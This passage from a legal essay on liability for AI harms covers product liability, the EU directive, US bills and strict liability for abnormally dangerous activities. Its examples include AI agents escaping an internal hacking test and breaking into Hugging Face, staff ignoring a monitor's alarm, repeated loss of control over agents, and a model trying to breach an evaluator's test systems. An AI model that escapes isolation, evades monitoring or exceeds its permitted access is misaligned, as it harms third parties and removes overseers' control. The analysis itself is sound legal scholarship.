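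But the smaller figure is harder to estimate, because a negligence insurer has to predict both how often accidents happen and what juries will think of the precautions. With 1,000 such deployments a year, a strict liability insurer would see about 10 claims and could begin to adjust its prices. A negligence insurer would see two, and those might reflect the juries' opinions more than the developers' conduct. Negligence also creates its own correlated risk, because if one court decides that an industry-wide testing practice is careless, every developer that followed it becomes liable at once.

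The usual insurance argument against strict liability is based on the mid-1980s, when American liability insurance became very expensive and some businesses could not buy it. George Priest (1987) blamed the expansion of strict liability, which had forced companies to cover risks they could neither predict nor control. Other scholars put more weight on falling interest rates and insurers' earlier underpricing, so the episode is weak evidence against strict liability itself.

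Workers' compensation suggests that predictable payments matter more to insurers than fault does. Employers pay regardless of fault, but statutes fix the benefits in advance, and insurers have covered the risk for more than a century. Nuclear insurers likewise accepted a waiver of fault defenses under a policy with a fixed limit. An AI insurer could probably cover strict liability for break-ins if the law capped its payments. Open-ended liability for everything a popular model does would be difficult to insure under either strict liability or negligence.

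## Product liability: when a model is a product and when it is defective

Product liability makes the companies that make or sell a defective product pay for the injuries it causes, even if they took reasonable care. Manufacturers have bought insurance against this liability for decades. Product liability is narrower than the strict liability in the earlier examples, because the patient in the dosing case would have to show that the chatbot is a product and that it was defective.

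### Why courts treated software as a service

In the nineteenth century, someone injured by a product could usually sue only the business that had sold it to them. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, describes how new technology changed this. After the car arrived, New York's highest court let a driver sue the manufacturer for negligence. Mass production later led courts to drop the requirement to prove negligence. They reasoned that a bottling company could test its bottles and spread the cost of accidents over all its sales, while an injured customer could rarely prove what had gone wrong in the factory.

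Courts did not extend this rule to doctors, accountants and architects, who use their judgment for one client at a time. Software was harder to classify, because a program written for one business looked like professional work, and even a program with millions of buyers was not a physical object. The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a 1998 summary of American law that judges often consult, compares mass-market software to goods and custom software to services.

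Courts were also reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), people became severely ill after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose which mushrooms to eat. A federal appeals court rejected their claim against the publisher because the ideas in a book are not a product. The court distinguished earlier cases about faulty aeronautical charts by comparing the charts to physical tools. A chatbot that gives a drug dose could be compared to either the book or the charts.

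Sharkey wants courts to decide whether software is a product by considering whether it is mass-produced and could cause widespread harm, rather than whether it is tangible. By that test ChatGPT is a product, because everyone gets the same underlying system. An agent trained on one law firm's files to imitate its work might still be a service, but that should not protect the developer of the agent's underlying model, which may be the same one ChatGPT uses. The test would also cover a mushroom guide with a large print run, so courts that adopted it would need another reason, probably freedom of speech, to keep protecting publishers.

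### Chatbots in court

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida ruled in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that a chatbot built on a large language model can be a product. Megan Garcia had sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its chatbots, killed himself. The judge let her product liability claims proceed only where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in its conversations. Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review the ruling, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

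The judge's distinction makes the dosing case harder for the patient, because the wrong dose was part of the chatbot's answer. The patient would have a stronger claim that the app itself was defective, for instance because it didn't check doses against a drug database.

Courts have also disagreed about other software. Ramakrishnan cites a 2025 Missouri appeals court ruling that Lyft's ride-hailing app is a product. In lawsuits over young people's use of social media, a federal judge in California treated features such as endless feeds as products. A California state judge refused to, partly because users do not all experience a platform in the same way. Users' experiences of chatbots vary even more, since a chatbot writes a new answer each time. But this variation is a weak reason to deny that chatbots are products, because the developer chooses the model and its safeguards for all users.

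The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI shows how unsettled the vocabulary is. It calls ChatGPT OpenAI's "primary consumer product" and in the next paragraph describes chatbots as providing an "online service". The choice between "product" and "service" makes little difference to the state's claims of deceptive practices and public nuisance, but it could decide a claim for strict product liability.

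In China, by contrast, the Hangzhou Internet Court treated generative AI as a service and therefore required proof of fault, according to news reports from early 2026. Press accounts of one judgment are weak evidence of how Chinese courts would handle a physical injury, but the reported reasoning is the same as the old American argument that software is a service.

### Models that nobody sold

Even if every court agreed that models are products, product liability would cover only products that somebody sold or distributed. Because of this limit, Ramakrishnan argues, product liability can supplement negligence but not replace it.

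If a developer guards its model's weights (the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model) so badly that an employee steals them, people injured by the stolen model have no product liability claim, because the developer never distributed it. Nor do people injured by an unreleased model that the developer lent to an outside tester who lost control of it. Negligence covers both cases because it concerns what the developer did and does not require a sale.

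It is less clear whether product liability covers open-weight models, which anyone can download. American product liability can apply to free products if the company gives them away to promote its business. A developer that releases a model to attract customers to its other services might be liable, while a university that releases one for research almost certainly would not.

The Hugging Face intrusion fits product liability less well than any other route to liability. OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 Sol to customers, but the copies that took part in the attack were running in OpenAI's own test, and OpenAI had never planned to release the prototype that did most of the damage. A pedestrian hit by a carmaker's prototype on a test drive would likewise have to sue for negligence. Hugging Face would also have trouble recovering its losses, since American product liability generally excludes pure economic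 loss.

Suppose that a customer's agent had broken into Hugging Face while doing ordinary programming work. OpenAI would have supplied that agent commercially, and Hugging Face would be a bystander. In a 1969 case about a car, California's highest court extended strict product liability to bystanders, who do not need a contract with the manufacturer. Deleted files might count as property damage, but staff time spent on cleanup probably would not.

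Courts could extend the rule to cover internal deployment, but Ramakrishnan warns that this would have side effects. Product liability applies to everyone in the chain of distribution. If courts dropped the commercial motive requirement to reach developers that release models for free, they might also make a hobbyist liable for putting one of those models into a free app. Judges could then make an exception for hobbyists, but each exception makes the law less predictable. Product liability is therefore least useful for internal deployment, where the activity-level argument for strict liability is strongest.

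### Three kinds of defect

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's design, such as a hairline crack that makes one soda bottle explode. Liability for it is truly strict, because the manufacturer pays however good its quality control was. Software rarely has such defects, since every copy is normally identical. A developer might cause one by loading a corrupted copy of a model onto some of its servers.

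Courts will probably not treat a tenfold dosing error as a manufacturing defect when the developer released exactly the model it had trained and tested. A patient could argue that the error is also a manufacturing defect because the developer meant the model to give correct doses. But nearly every accident involves a product that did something its maker did not want, so if that were enough, the separate rules for design defects would rarely matter.

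A design defect affects every copy. The claimant complains about the blueprint itself, for example because the chatbot had no way to check doses.

A warning defect is a failure to tell people about a danger that is not obvious. Most American courts ask whether the warning was reasonable, so a warning claim is close to a negligence claim. A general notice that chatbots make mistakes may not be enough if the developer knows that its model often confuses milligrams with micrograms. A warning usually does not excuse a design that the developer could easily have made safer.

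The duty to warn can continue after the sale. Sharkey compares it to the duty of prescription drug manufacturers, who must update their labels when new dangers emerge. Sharkey argues that lawsuits would push AI developers to monitor their models after release and would give regulators information they now lack. The argument is plausible for injuries that victims can document themselves, but less so when the main evidence is the company's own research.

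### Two tests for a design defect

Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. The strictest version requires the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a practical change that would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. Sharkey notes that few courts have adopted this version but most use some form of risk-utility test.

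The two tests can produce different results in the dosing case. The table uses the earlier example, where a check against a drug database costs $3 million a year and catches 80 percent of dangerous answers.

| Dangerous answers before any check | Database check? | Injuries a year | Risk-utility test | Consumer-expectation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | No | 100 | Defective | Defective |
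| 1 in 20,000 | Yes | 20 | Not defective | Defective |
| 1 in 100,000 | No | 20 | Not defective | Defective |

The results in the risk-utility column match those from the Hand formula, so leaving out the check is a defect only at the higher error rate. A patient who would lose a negligence claim would therefore usually lose a product liability claim too, even though lawyers call it strict liability.

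The consumer-expectation column is based on the assumption that no reasonable user expects a tenfold overdose, however rare such errors are. The developer then pays for the remaining 20 injuries, about $1 million a year. In the bottom row, the developer still has no reason to buy the check, because it would spend $3 million to save $800,000 in damages. The test therefore changes who bears the loss but not how careful the developer is. Not buying the check is also the right decision for society.

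The risk-utility test does differ from negligence in its burden of proof and in its treatment of sellers. Ramakrishnan quotes a standard California jury instruction under which the claimant must prove that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm, and the defendant must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. If the jury cannot tell which of the two error rates is right, the patient loses in negligence but wins under this instruction. A pharmacy chain that sold a defective chatbot could also be liable even if it was not careless itself.

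Jurors should also weigh only the burden of adding the missing check against the harm it would have prevented. If they weighed the whole chatbot's benefits against its dangers, they would excuse nearly every flaw, because a popular chatbot's total benefits would outweigh almost any risk.

The consumer-expectation test is harder to apply to subtler mistakes, such as failing to recognize appendicitis from a vague description, because ordinary users have no settled view of how often a chatbot should catch it. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's highest court limited the test to cases where everyday experience is enough to judge a product's safety. The dosing error probably qualifies, but the appendicitis patient would need to use the risk-utility test and present expert testimony.

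Advertising can raise what people are entitled to expect. Florida alleges that OpenAI's social media posts promoted ChatGPT as a way to manage users' healthcare, and that its advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT makes mistakes. If these allegations are true, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that users should have distrusted a simple answer about a dose.

### Intended uses and alternative designs

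Tests for design defects developed around products with a known purpose. A jury can compare two ladders because both are for climbing, but a general-purpose model has no similarly defined set of uses. A developer might argue that it never intended its chatbot to give medical advice.

That argument should usually fail, because manufacturers are responsible for foreseeable uses as well as intended ones. Developers know that people ask chatbots about medicines, and a clause in the terms of service does not make the practice less foreseeable. Foreseeability limits liability only for unusual uses, such as a factory connecting a chatbot to a chemical reactor without telling the developer.

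It is harder to say what counts as an alternative design. A claimant can propose changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), the filters and the outside tools, because the developer chooses them. But Ramakrishnan points out that training finds the model's weights through an automated search by trial and error, so nobody designed the particular feature that produced the wrong dose.

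A claimant's expert could retrain the model to answer the patient's question correctly, but this would do little to prove the original design defective. Under the Restatement, an alternative design does not count if it introduces dangers at least as great as the one it removes. The new version might, for example, prevent 10 injuries a year from overdoses of one drug but cause 15 through mistakes about other drugs. To rule this out, the expert would have to test it across a wide range of questions, which would cost far more than a $50,000 claim is worth.

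A comparison with a competitor's model is easier to make. If a competing model released at the same time makes half as many dosing errors, that is good evidence that a safer design was feasible. But that model might be slower, cost more or give worse advice about something else, and a jury would have to decide how much those differences matter. A separate safeguard such as the database check is simpler to evaluate because it doesn't change the model's other answers.

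Refusing every question about doses is also an alternative design, and it would prevent every wrong answer. It fails the risk-utility test if, as in the earlier example, refusals lead to more injuries than answers do. The consumer-expectation test gives less protection against over-refusal because it depends on what went wrong with the answer, not on the injuries that other answers prevented.

### When a sound model ends up in a faulty service

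Many people use a model through a service that another company has built on it. American law then treats the model's developer much like a supplier of parts. Under the Restatement, the supplier is liable if the part was defective and the defect caused the harm. It is also liable if it played a substantial role in building the part into the finished product and doing so made the product defective.

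Suppose a pharmacy chain gives its chatbot a dosing list in which some decimal points are missing, and the model repeats the figures as written. The model is sound, so only the chain is liable. However, if the developer's engineers helped the chain set up the list and noticed the missing decimal points, the developer could be liable for its part in the integration. If the list is right and the model misreads it, the model is a defective component and an injured patient can sue both companies.

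Under this rule, the judge in *Garcia* allowed the claim against Google to proceed because Garcia had alleged that Google took a substantial part in integrating its models into Character.AI.

Sharkey would go further and sometimes make developers responsible for dangers that others add, relying on *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019). In that case, the US Supreme Court held that manufacturers of ship equipment could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. By analogy, a developer that learned customers were adapting its image generator to produce child sexual abuse material might have to warn people or build in safeguards.

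The analogy is weak for most general-purpose models. The Court limited the duty to equipment that requires a dangerous part, and it was interpreting maritime law, which governs accidents at sea. A language model does not need a pharmacy chain's faulty dosing list to work. The developer also cannot inspect every list its customers upload, whereas an equipment manufacturer knows which parts its machine needs.

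The component rule therefore puts most of the cost on whoever made the mistake, which encourages care. But the company responsible may be a startup with only $2 million. Someone must also work out whether the model or the service was at fault, which a patient with only a transcript cannot do.

### Products, procedures and third parties

Sharkey considers product liability's focus on the product an advantage, because developers' practices are often opaque. But Ramakrishnan considers this focus a problem, because some of the most important mistakes are in the procedures for testing and monitoring a model.

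Suppose a developer's software flags suspicious activity by an agent, and the employee reviewing the alerts ignores a clear warning. The design of both the agent and the software may still be sound. Something similar happened at OpenAI on 27 June, when staff let the hacking test continue after an alarm. A jury can easily judge that decision under negligence, but an instruction to consider "the cost of an alternative design" would not help it do so.

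Ramakrishnan adds that liability might depend on irrelevant technical details. For example, a developer could use a separate model to monitor its other models. A flaw in that monitor is a product defect if the monitor is part of the system that customers buy, but may fall outside product liability if the monitor runs independently inside the company.

Sharkey, whom Ramakrishnan quotes, answers that claimants can use a developer's decisions about training data and testing to support a product claim. They can often sue in negligence as well. But a California appeals court held in *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998) that a jury could not find both that a car's design was free of defects and that the manufacturer had designed it negligently. Ramakrishnan worries that a jury's confusion about the product claim could therefore affect its decision on negligence.

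This objection is fairly weak in the dosing case, where the patient can point to a missing safeguard in the chatbot itself. It is much stronger when an agent works for days and safety depends on people watching it and stepping in.

Ramakrishnan's other objection concerns third parties. Product liability developed to protect consumers, and some of its tests still assess safety from the buyer's perspective. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued the manufacturer of fertilizer that they said the bombers had used. A federal appeals court dismissed the claim partly because the fertilizer was no less safe than a farmer would expect, although farmers' expectations had little to do with the risk to people in an office building.

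The bombing was deliberate, but an accidental break-in by an AI agent raises the same problem. Someone who buys an agent to finish difficult programming tasks may like that it keeps trying after it hits an obstacle. The owner of a computer it tries to break into did not choose the agent and has different expectations. The risk-utility test handles such cases better because it can count harm to anyone. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts could also consider legitimate expectations of safety in general, not just those of consumers, but doubts that American courts and legislatures have much interest in the change.

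Despite these objections, Ramakrishnan is open to a form of strict product liability for egregious behavior, such as a chatbot encouraging a user's obviously psychotic delusions. This would resemble Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule for negligence, except that even a careful developer would be liable.

### The EU directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the European Union's 1985 product liability rules and treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. The claimant must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not fault. The changes are likely to lead to more claims, according to Inside Privacy.

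The directive's preamble says that information is not a product, which leaves some doubt about the dosing case. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and was hurt. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that a wrong dose is also just bad information. The patient could reasonably reply that the chatbot's software produced the error itself, whereas the newspaper accurately reproduced a human author's mistake.

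A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, or that EU or national law requires. Courts must consider how the maker presented the product, its foreseeable uses, its ability to keep learning and the relevant safety requirements, including those for cybersecurity. Because the test refers to "a person", not the buyer, it suits third parties better than the American consumer-expectation test. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so a rival model's lower error rate would not by itself prove a defect.

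Courts normally judge a product's safety as of the date it went on the market. If the developer keeps control of a model through updates, the relevant period extends until that control ends. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers therefore cannot defend today's answers on the ground that the model met the standards at its release.

Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* highlights new rules that let a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has made a plausible case. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use, which should help the patient in the dosing case.

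The appendicitis patient could use a different presumption, which applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The patient then need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court presumes it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The presumptions give claimants much of what the Commission's abandoned AI Liability Directive would have offered, without requiring proof of fault, but only for harms that the product liability rules cover.

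Companies also have a development-risk defense. A manufacturer is not liable if the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time could not have revealed the defect. This is narrower than a defense of reasonable care, because the cost of finding the defect is irrelevant. It should fail in the dosing case, since the developer could have discovered the error by asking the model about doses. It might succeed if an agent developed a new kind of deception that no existing test could detect. The defense does not cover known dangers that the developer cannot fix, so a developer could not escape liability by saying that all language models sometimes invent facts. Member states that meet certain conditions may remove the defense for particular kinds of products.

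The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It excludes property that people use only for work and data that they use professionally. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) describes it as rules on damage to natural persons, meaning people, not companies. A company such as Hugging Face could not use it to recover the cost of a break-in, wherever the agents came from.

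Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside commercial activity. Charging for it, or collecting personal data for purposes other than improving security or compatibility, generally makes the supply commercial. A company that builds exempt software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. A patient hurt by a pharmacy chain's chatbot could therefore still claim compensation even if the chatbot was built on a free model.

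The 27 member states must pass national laws to implement the directive by 9 December 2026. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in June that only about a third had published draft bills. If a country misses the deadline, a claimant there generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company, though judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

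The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. The original wording was "after 9 December", which the EU corrected in May. Chatbots already on the market will presumably stay under the 1985 rules until a major update turns them into a new product, and courts will have to decide how large that update must be.

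### American bills

American lawmakers have proposed several statutes that would declare AI systems to be products. They differ a good deal in how strict they are.

*Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a summary by Durbin and Hawley of their federal bill, lists four claims against developers: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and an unreasonably dangerous or defective product. The summary does not classify them as strict or fault-based. In ordinary American law, design and warning claims mostly depend on what was reasonable. A company that breaks an express promise about its product is liable no matter how hard it tried to keep that promise. The fourth claim is worded like the traditional rule of strict product liability.

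The AI LEAD Act would let victims collect from the deployer when the developer is insolvent or out of a court's reach. The deployer could then try to recover the money from the developer, but would get little back if the developer was bankrupt. Companies could not use contracts to limit their liability unreasonably. States could keep stronger protections that are in line with the act's principles.

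New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 is much stricter. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, reports that chatbot providers would have a duty to ensure that their chatbots do not injure users, and could be liable even if they had taken all reasonable care. The bill is based on model legislation, the *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), which makes a provider liable for "any injury it caused a user through the use of its chatbot" and does not mention a defect.

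On that wording, the appendicitis patient would have to prove only that the chatbot's answer caused the injury. A developer could be liable for reasonable advice that turned out to be wrong, so this proposal gives developers a stronger incentive to refuse medical questions than any other here. The stricter liability is only to users, though third parties could still bring ordinary product claims because a separate clause declares chatbots to be products. The economic argument recommends the reverse, because third parties, unlike users, cannot choose another chatbot.

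A New Jersey Assembly committee approved the bill on 19 October by five votes to one, with one abstention or absence. By 17 November it was awaiting a decision by the Appropriations Committee. The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026) has nearly the same liability clause. NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, opposes the Illinois bill. It argues that the bill's core mistake is to treat AI systems as products, since the state's fraud and negligence laws already cover bad actors. Those laws do little for a patient who cannot prove carelessness, and the bill's supporters want to solve that problem.

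The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has published a template bill for states, separate from its proposal for strict liability. The bill, Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Courts would decide whether a model was defective under existing state law, but would also consider whether people could realistically intervene to stop it, whether the developer's safety protocols were reasonable, and how well the developer had tested it. These added factors meet part of Ramakrishnan's objection about procedures, but they make a design claim look even more like negligence. A claim for failure to warn would require proof that the developer knew or should have known of the risk.

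Tsalidis also tries to make proof easier. Developers would have to keep records for at least six years, and a court could hold missing records against them. They could not argue in their defence that the model had acted autonomously. A developer would escape responsibility for someone else's changes to its model only if it proved that those changes had caused the harm and that it could not reasonably have foreseen them. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) would not count as such a change. A pharmacy chain and the developer could each be liable for the patient's whole loss if both had helped cause it, and the court would then divide the cost between them.

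| Measure | What the claimant must show | Strict or fault-based? |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive | A defect | Strict, except for undiscoverable defects |
| AI LEAD Act | Defective design or failure to warn | Probably fault-based in substance |
| AI LEAD Act | Breach of an express warranty | Strict |
| AI LEAD Act | An unreasonably dangerous or defective product | Probably strict |
| New Jersey A5607 | An injury to a user | Strict, apparently without a defect |
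| Future of Life Institute bill | A manufacturing defect | Strict |
| Future of Life Institute bill | A design defect | Depends on state law, with added factors about care |
| Future of Life Institute bill | Failure to warn | Fault-based |

None of these measures clearly covers an accident like the Hugging Face intrusion. The New Jersey bill's strict duty is to users, and Hugging Face was not using a chatbot. The Future of Life Institute's bill lists the security of a model's weights among the signs of a defect, so it was evidently meant to cover more than ordinary sales. But it relies on state product law, which generally requires a sale or distribution. The AI LEAD Act comes closest because it would create liability for harm to businesses as well as consumers, and its definition of a developer includes a company that builds an AI system for its own commercial use. A court might read that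 definition to include internal testing, but Hugging Face would still have to show that a model built to find and exploit security flaws was defective because it did so in the wrong place.

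## Abnormally dangerous activity: does building frontier models qualify?

The rule for abnormally dangerous activities requires neither a product nor a defect. A company that blasts rock with dynamite must pay for roofs damaged by flying stones, however carefully it laid the charge. Because liability depends on the activity, not a sale, the rule could cover a developer's purely internal tests, which product liability cannot. A claimant would have to persuade a judge that building or running frontier models belongs in the same class as blasting. No American court seems to have ruled on that yet.

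### From a reservoir to two conditions

The rule comes from an English case in which men digging a reservoir that John Rylands wanted for a cotton mill found five old mine shafts. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) explains that nobody knew how badly the shafts had been filled, or that they led through old workings into the coal mine of a neighbor, Fletcher. Water broke through in 1860 and again in 1861, and Fletcher had to close the mine.

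Fletcher won even though Rylands had not been careless. Justice Blackburn wrote in 1866 that a person who brings onto their land "anything likely to do mischief if it escapes" keeps it there at their own peril. The House of Lords agreed in 1868. Burst reservoirs had killed more than 300 people in recent memory, which may have influenced the judges.

An AI agent in an isolated test environment resembles that reservoir. In Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), the business law professor Deven Desai suggests lawyers could use the rule against a company that loses control of such an agent. But English courts have narrowed the rule since 1868. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), solvent from a tannery seeped into a water company's borehole, and the tannery was not liable because nobody could have foreseen that kind of harm. The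 defendant need not have foreseen how that kind of harm would happen, though, which would help someone suing an AI developer. In 2003 the House of Lords said the rule does not cover personal injury, so an English patient could not use it in the dosing case.

American courts do allow claims for personal injury. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, a 1977 volume in the same series as the product liability Restatement, tells judges to weigh six factors in section 520:

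- whether the activity creates a high degree of risk to people, land or belongings
- whether the harm is likely to be great
- whether reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk
- whether the activity is uncommon
- whether it is in an unsuitable place
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community

The judge, not the jury, decides whether an activity qualifies. If it does, the defendant is strictly liable only for the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. In a 1954 case in Washington state, distant blasting frightened mother mink on a fur farm into killing their young. The farmer could not recover under strict liability, because blasting is considered dangerous for its flying debris and shock waves, not for its effect on nervous animals.

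Section 20 of the Restatement (Third), published in 2010, reduces the six factors to two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Location and value are no longer separate factors. Many state courts still use the older six-factor test.

### The leaking tank car

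The leading American case on the role of care is *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990). In January 1979 American Cyanamid loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, into a railroad tank car in Louisiana. At a switching yard near Chicago, workers saw the liquid gushing from the bottom of the car. The authorities evacuated nearby homes. About a quarter of the load had leaked, and the state made the railroad that ran the yard spend about $981,000 on decontamination. The railroad sued, and the trial judge held Cyanamid strictly liable.

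The federal appeals court reversed. Judge Richard Posner pointed out that acrylonitrile does not corrode the valves of a properly maintained tank car. The leak happened because someone was careless, whether at Cyanamid, at the company that owned the car or at one of the railroads. Posner reasoned that if care can prevent a type of accident, negligence liability already gives companies enough reason to prevent it. He reserved strict liability for activities where care achieves little and the better remedy is to move, change or reduce the activity, which is the activity-level argument again.

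Posner also wrote that activities, not substances, are abnormally dangerous. A claimant therefore has to show that the developer does something dangerous with a model, not just that the model has dangerous abilities.

On this reasoning, stronger evidence that OpenAI ignored warnings before July would weaken a strict liability claim by Hugging Face, because it would suggest that ordinary care could have prevented the intrusion. UK Human Rights Blog reaches a similar conclusion under English law. It says judges have little reason to create a stricter rule because most of the reported incidents could support a negligence claim. But it also says that such a claim might fail if OpenAI could not reasonably have known about the flaw in its software.

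A court can also learn little from one careless accident about how much danger remains when developers are careful. In the worked example, an agent deployment had a 1 percent chance of a major accident with full care and a 2 percent chance with basic care. Suppose 900 of 1,000 deployments get full care and 100 get basic care. The careful deployments cause nine accidents and the others cause two, one of which full care would have prevented. A judge who saw only that one would conclude that negligence was adequate, although care could not have prevented the other ten. Posner's question is a good one, but courts should answer it by looking at the whole activity, not only the accident before them.

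### Which activity, and how common is it?

More than a billion people use AI, but only a few companies train frontier models. Whether the activity is in common usage therefore depends on whether the judge defines it as using AI or training frontier models.

Even if the activity is described as training, a court could still find that it is in common usage. The comments to the Restatement (Third) treat supplying electricity as common usage, even though a single company may supply a whole town, because the wires reach nearly every home. A developer that offers a chatbot to hundreds of millions of people is much like that company. Blasting is different because most people benefit from tunnels and mines without having dynamite at home.

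Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that both the company hosting a model and its user should be strictly liable for harm from "testing or using" it. That description is too broad to qualify as an abnormally dangerous activity, because using a model is now about as common as driving. It would also make an office worker strictly liable if an AI agent broke into a computer system while doing a routine task.

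The description of the activity has to fit what the developer was doing before anything went wrong. Desai, in the Factkeepers article, thinks lawyers could make a strong case about "rogue AI" that runs wild and is not available to most people. But a rogue agent is an accident, not an activity anyone sets out to carry on. By the same reasoning, driving would count as uncommon because crashing cars is uncommon.

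The case for strict liability is stronger if the activity is described more narrowly, as testing the hacking ability of the most capable models with their safeguards reduced. Few companies do this and no household is connected to it, but such testing may become more common. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread as more developers catch up, and cites an April 2026 prediction by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, that open models from China would match his company's newest hacking abilities within a year and a half. If hundreds of companies came to run such tests, a court applying the Restatement (Third) would have to stop treating them as abnormally dangerous, even if each test was as dangerous as before. This odd result is one reason Shavell wants courts to drop the requirement that the activity not be in common use.

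### How much danger remains after care?

Neither Restatement sets a numerical threshold for a "highly significant" risk. A risk can be significant because harm is likely or because the harm would be enormous. The deployment in the worked example has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion in harm even with full care, so it would probably qualify if much of that harm was physical.

The dosing chatbot is harder to classify. With the database check in place, it injured 20 people a year in 50 million questions, or one per 2.5 million. The size of the risk depends on whether a judge considers a single answer, which carries almost no risk, or a year of service, in which 20 injuries are nearly certain. Cars raise the same difficulty, and courts have avoided it by treating driving as common usage.

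One kind of evidence claimants can offer about the remaining risk is developers' admission that they do not know what their own technology can do, which Henson (2024) relies on in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*. That admission shows uncertainty more than danger, since an untested model may turn out to be harmless. The defense could even use it to argue that a risk nobody understands is unforeseeable. A court that followed *Cambridge Water* would reject this argument if the general type of harm was foreseeable. For example, OpenAI could know that agents built to hack might hack someone without predicting the agents' message board.

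The warnings in Anthropic's share offering, which Desai would use, are weak evidence of how large the risk is. Weil quotes a more useful statement, which bears directly on whether reasonable care is enough. Anthropic told California lawmakers in 2024 that AI safety was a "nascent field" where researchers were still working out best practices. Weil infers that a developer could follow every known practice and still release a model that shuts down a city's power grid, and that the responsible choice may be to wait until the techniques improve.

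Near misses are probably the best evidence. If California can prove that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times, a court could examine how many of those episodes happened despite proper precautions. Porcaro also describes a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, about a model that tried to breach the institute's test systems to find answers to an impossible task.

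OpenAI can point to the lower rate of attacks when it reran its test under customers' conditions, which suggests that care works well in ordinary use. This is weaker evidence about tests that have to reduce the safeguards to measure a model's full ability, leaving isolation and monitoring as the remaining precautions. Nobody has published a good estimate of how often isolation and monitoring fail when a company does them properly.

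The Restatement (Third) also considers what happens when "all actors", including the victims, take care. OpenAI could point to the login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed, but those users could not have fixed the software flaws that let the agents escape.

### Does a computer intrusion count as physical harm?

The Restatement (Third) limits strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to physical harm, meaning injury to the body or damage to land and tangible property. An agent that copies files and steals passwords does not damage the machines. Its victims may have to pay for a cleanup, as the railroad did in the tank car case, but there the chemical had threatened to contaminate soil and water.

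Porcaro admits that the claim is therefore not a "slam-dunk", but thinks courts could extend the doctrine, especially where a digital attack leads to physical harm. An attack on a hospital or a water plant could clearly cause such harm. A judge might therefore accept that testing hacking agents creates a highly significant risk of physical harm and classify the testing as abnormally dangerous. Hugging Face would still lose, because strict liability would cover only physical harm, and the company suffered none.

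The legal distinction between data and physical property is not completely firm. In 2026 an English court held Saudi Arabia liable for trespass to goods after it infected a critic's phones with spyware. UK Human Rights Blog notes that the infection was deliberate and that no court has decided a similar case about an unintentional entry. Some American judges might also find property damage if AI agents wiped a company's servers or made them unusable.

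### When somebody else is running the model

Courts apply this rule to people who use dangerous things but have generally refused to apply it to those who sell them. Ramakrishnan cites a 1985 case in which Oregon's highest court required the danger to come from the activity itself, not from its improper use. The Restatement (Third) applies the same reasoning to guns, since selling a gun does not itself injure anyone. In 1989, a federal appeals court applied a similar limit to the chemical company Monsanto, which had sold toxic PCBs to Westinghouse. Westinghouse's waste polluted several sites in Indiana, and the court held that any dangerous activity was Westinghouse's.

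Weil replies that guns are a special case. Since 2005, Congress has shielded gun makers from most suits over crimes committed with their guns, and no one can make a gun that can be used to defend a home but not to commit a murder. AI developers can build safeguards that separate good uses from bad ones. This reply shows that developers have some control over the risk, but the better those safeguards work, the harder it is to show that a large risk remains despite reasonable care.

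The comparison with guns is weaker for unintended harm, because the gun cases concerned buyers who meant to shoot someone. When an AI agent breaks into a stranger's computers during an ordinary programming task, nobody has misused it, and the danger comes from the agent's own behavior.

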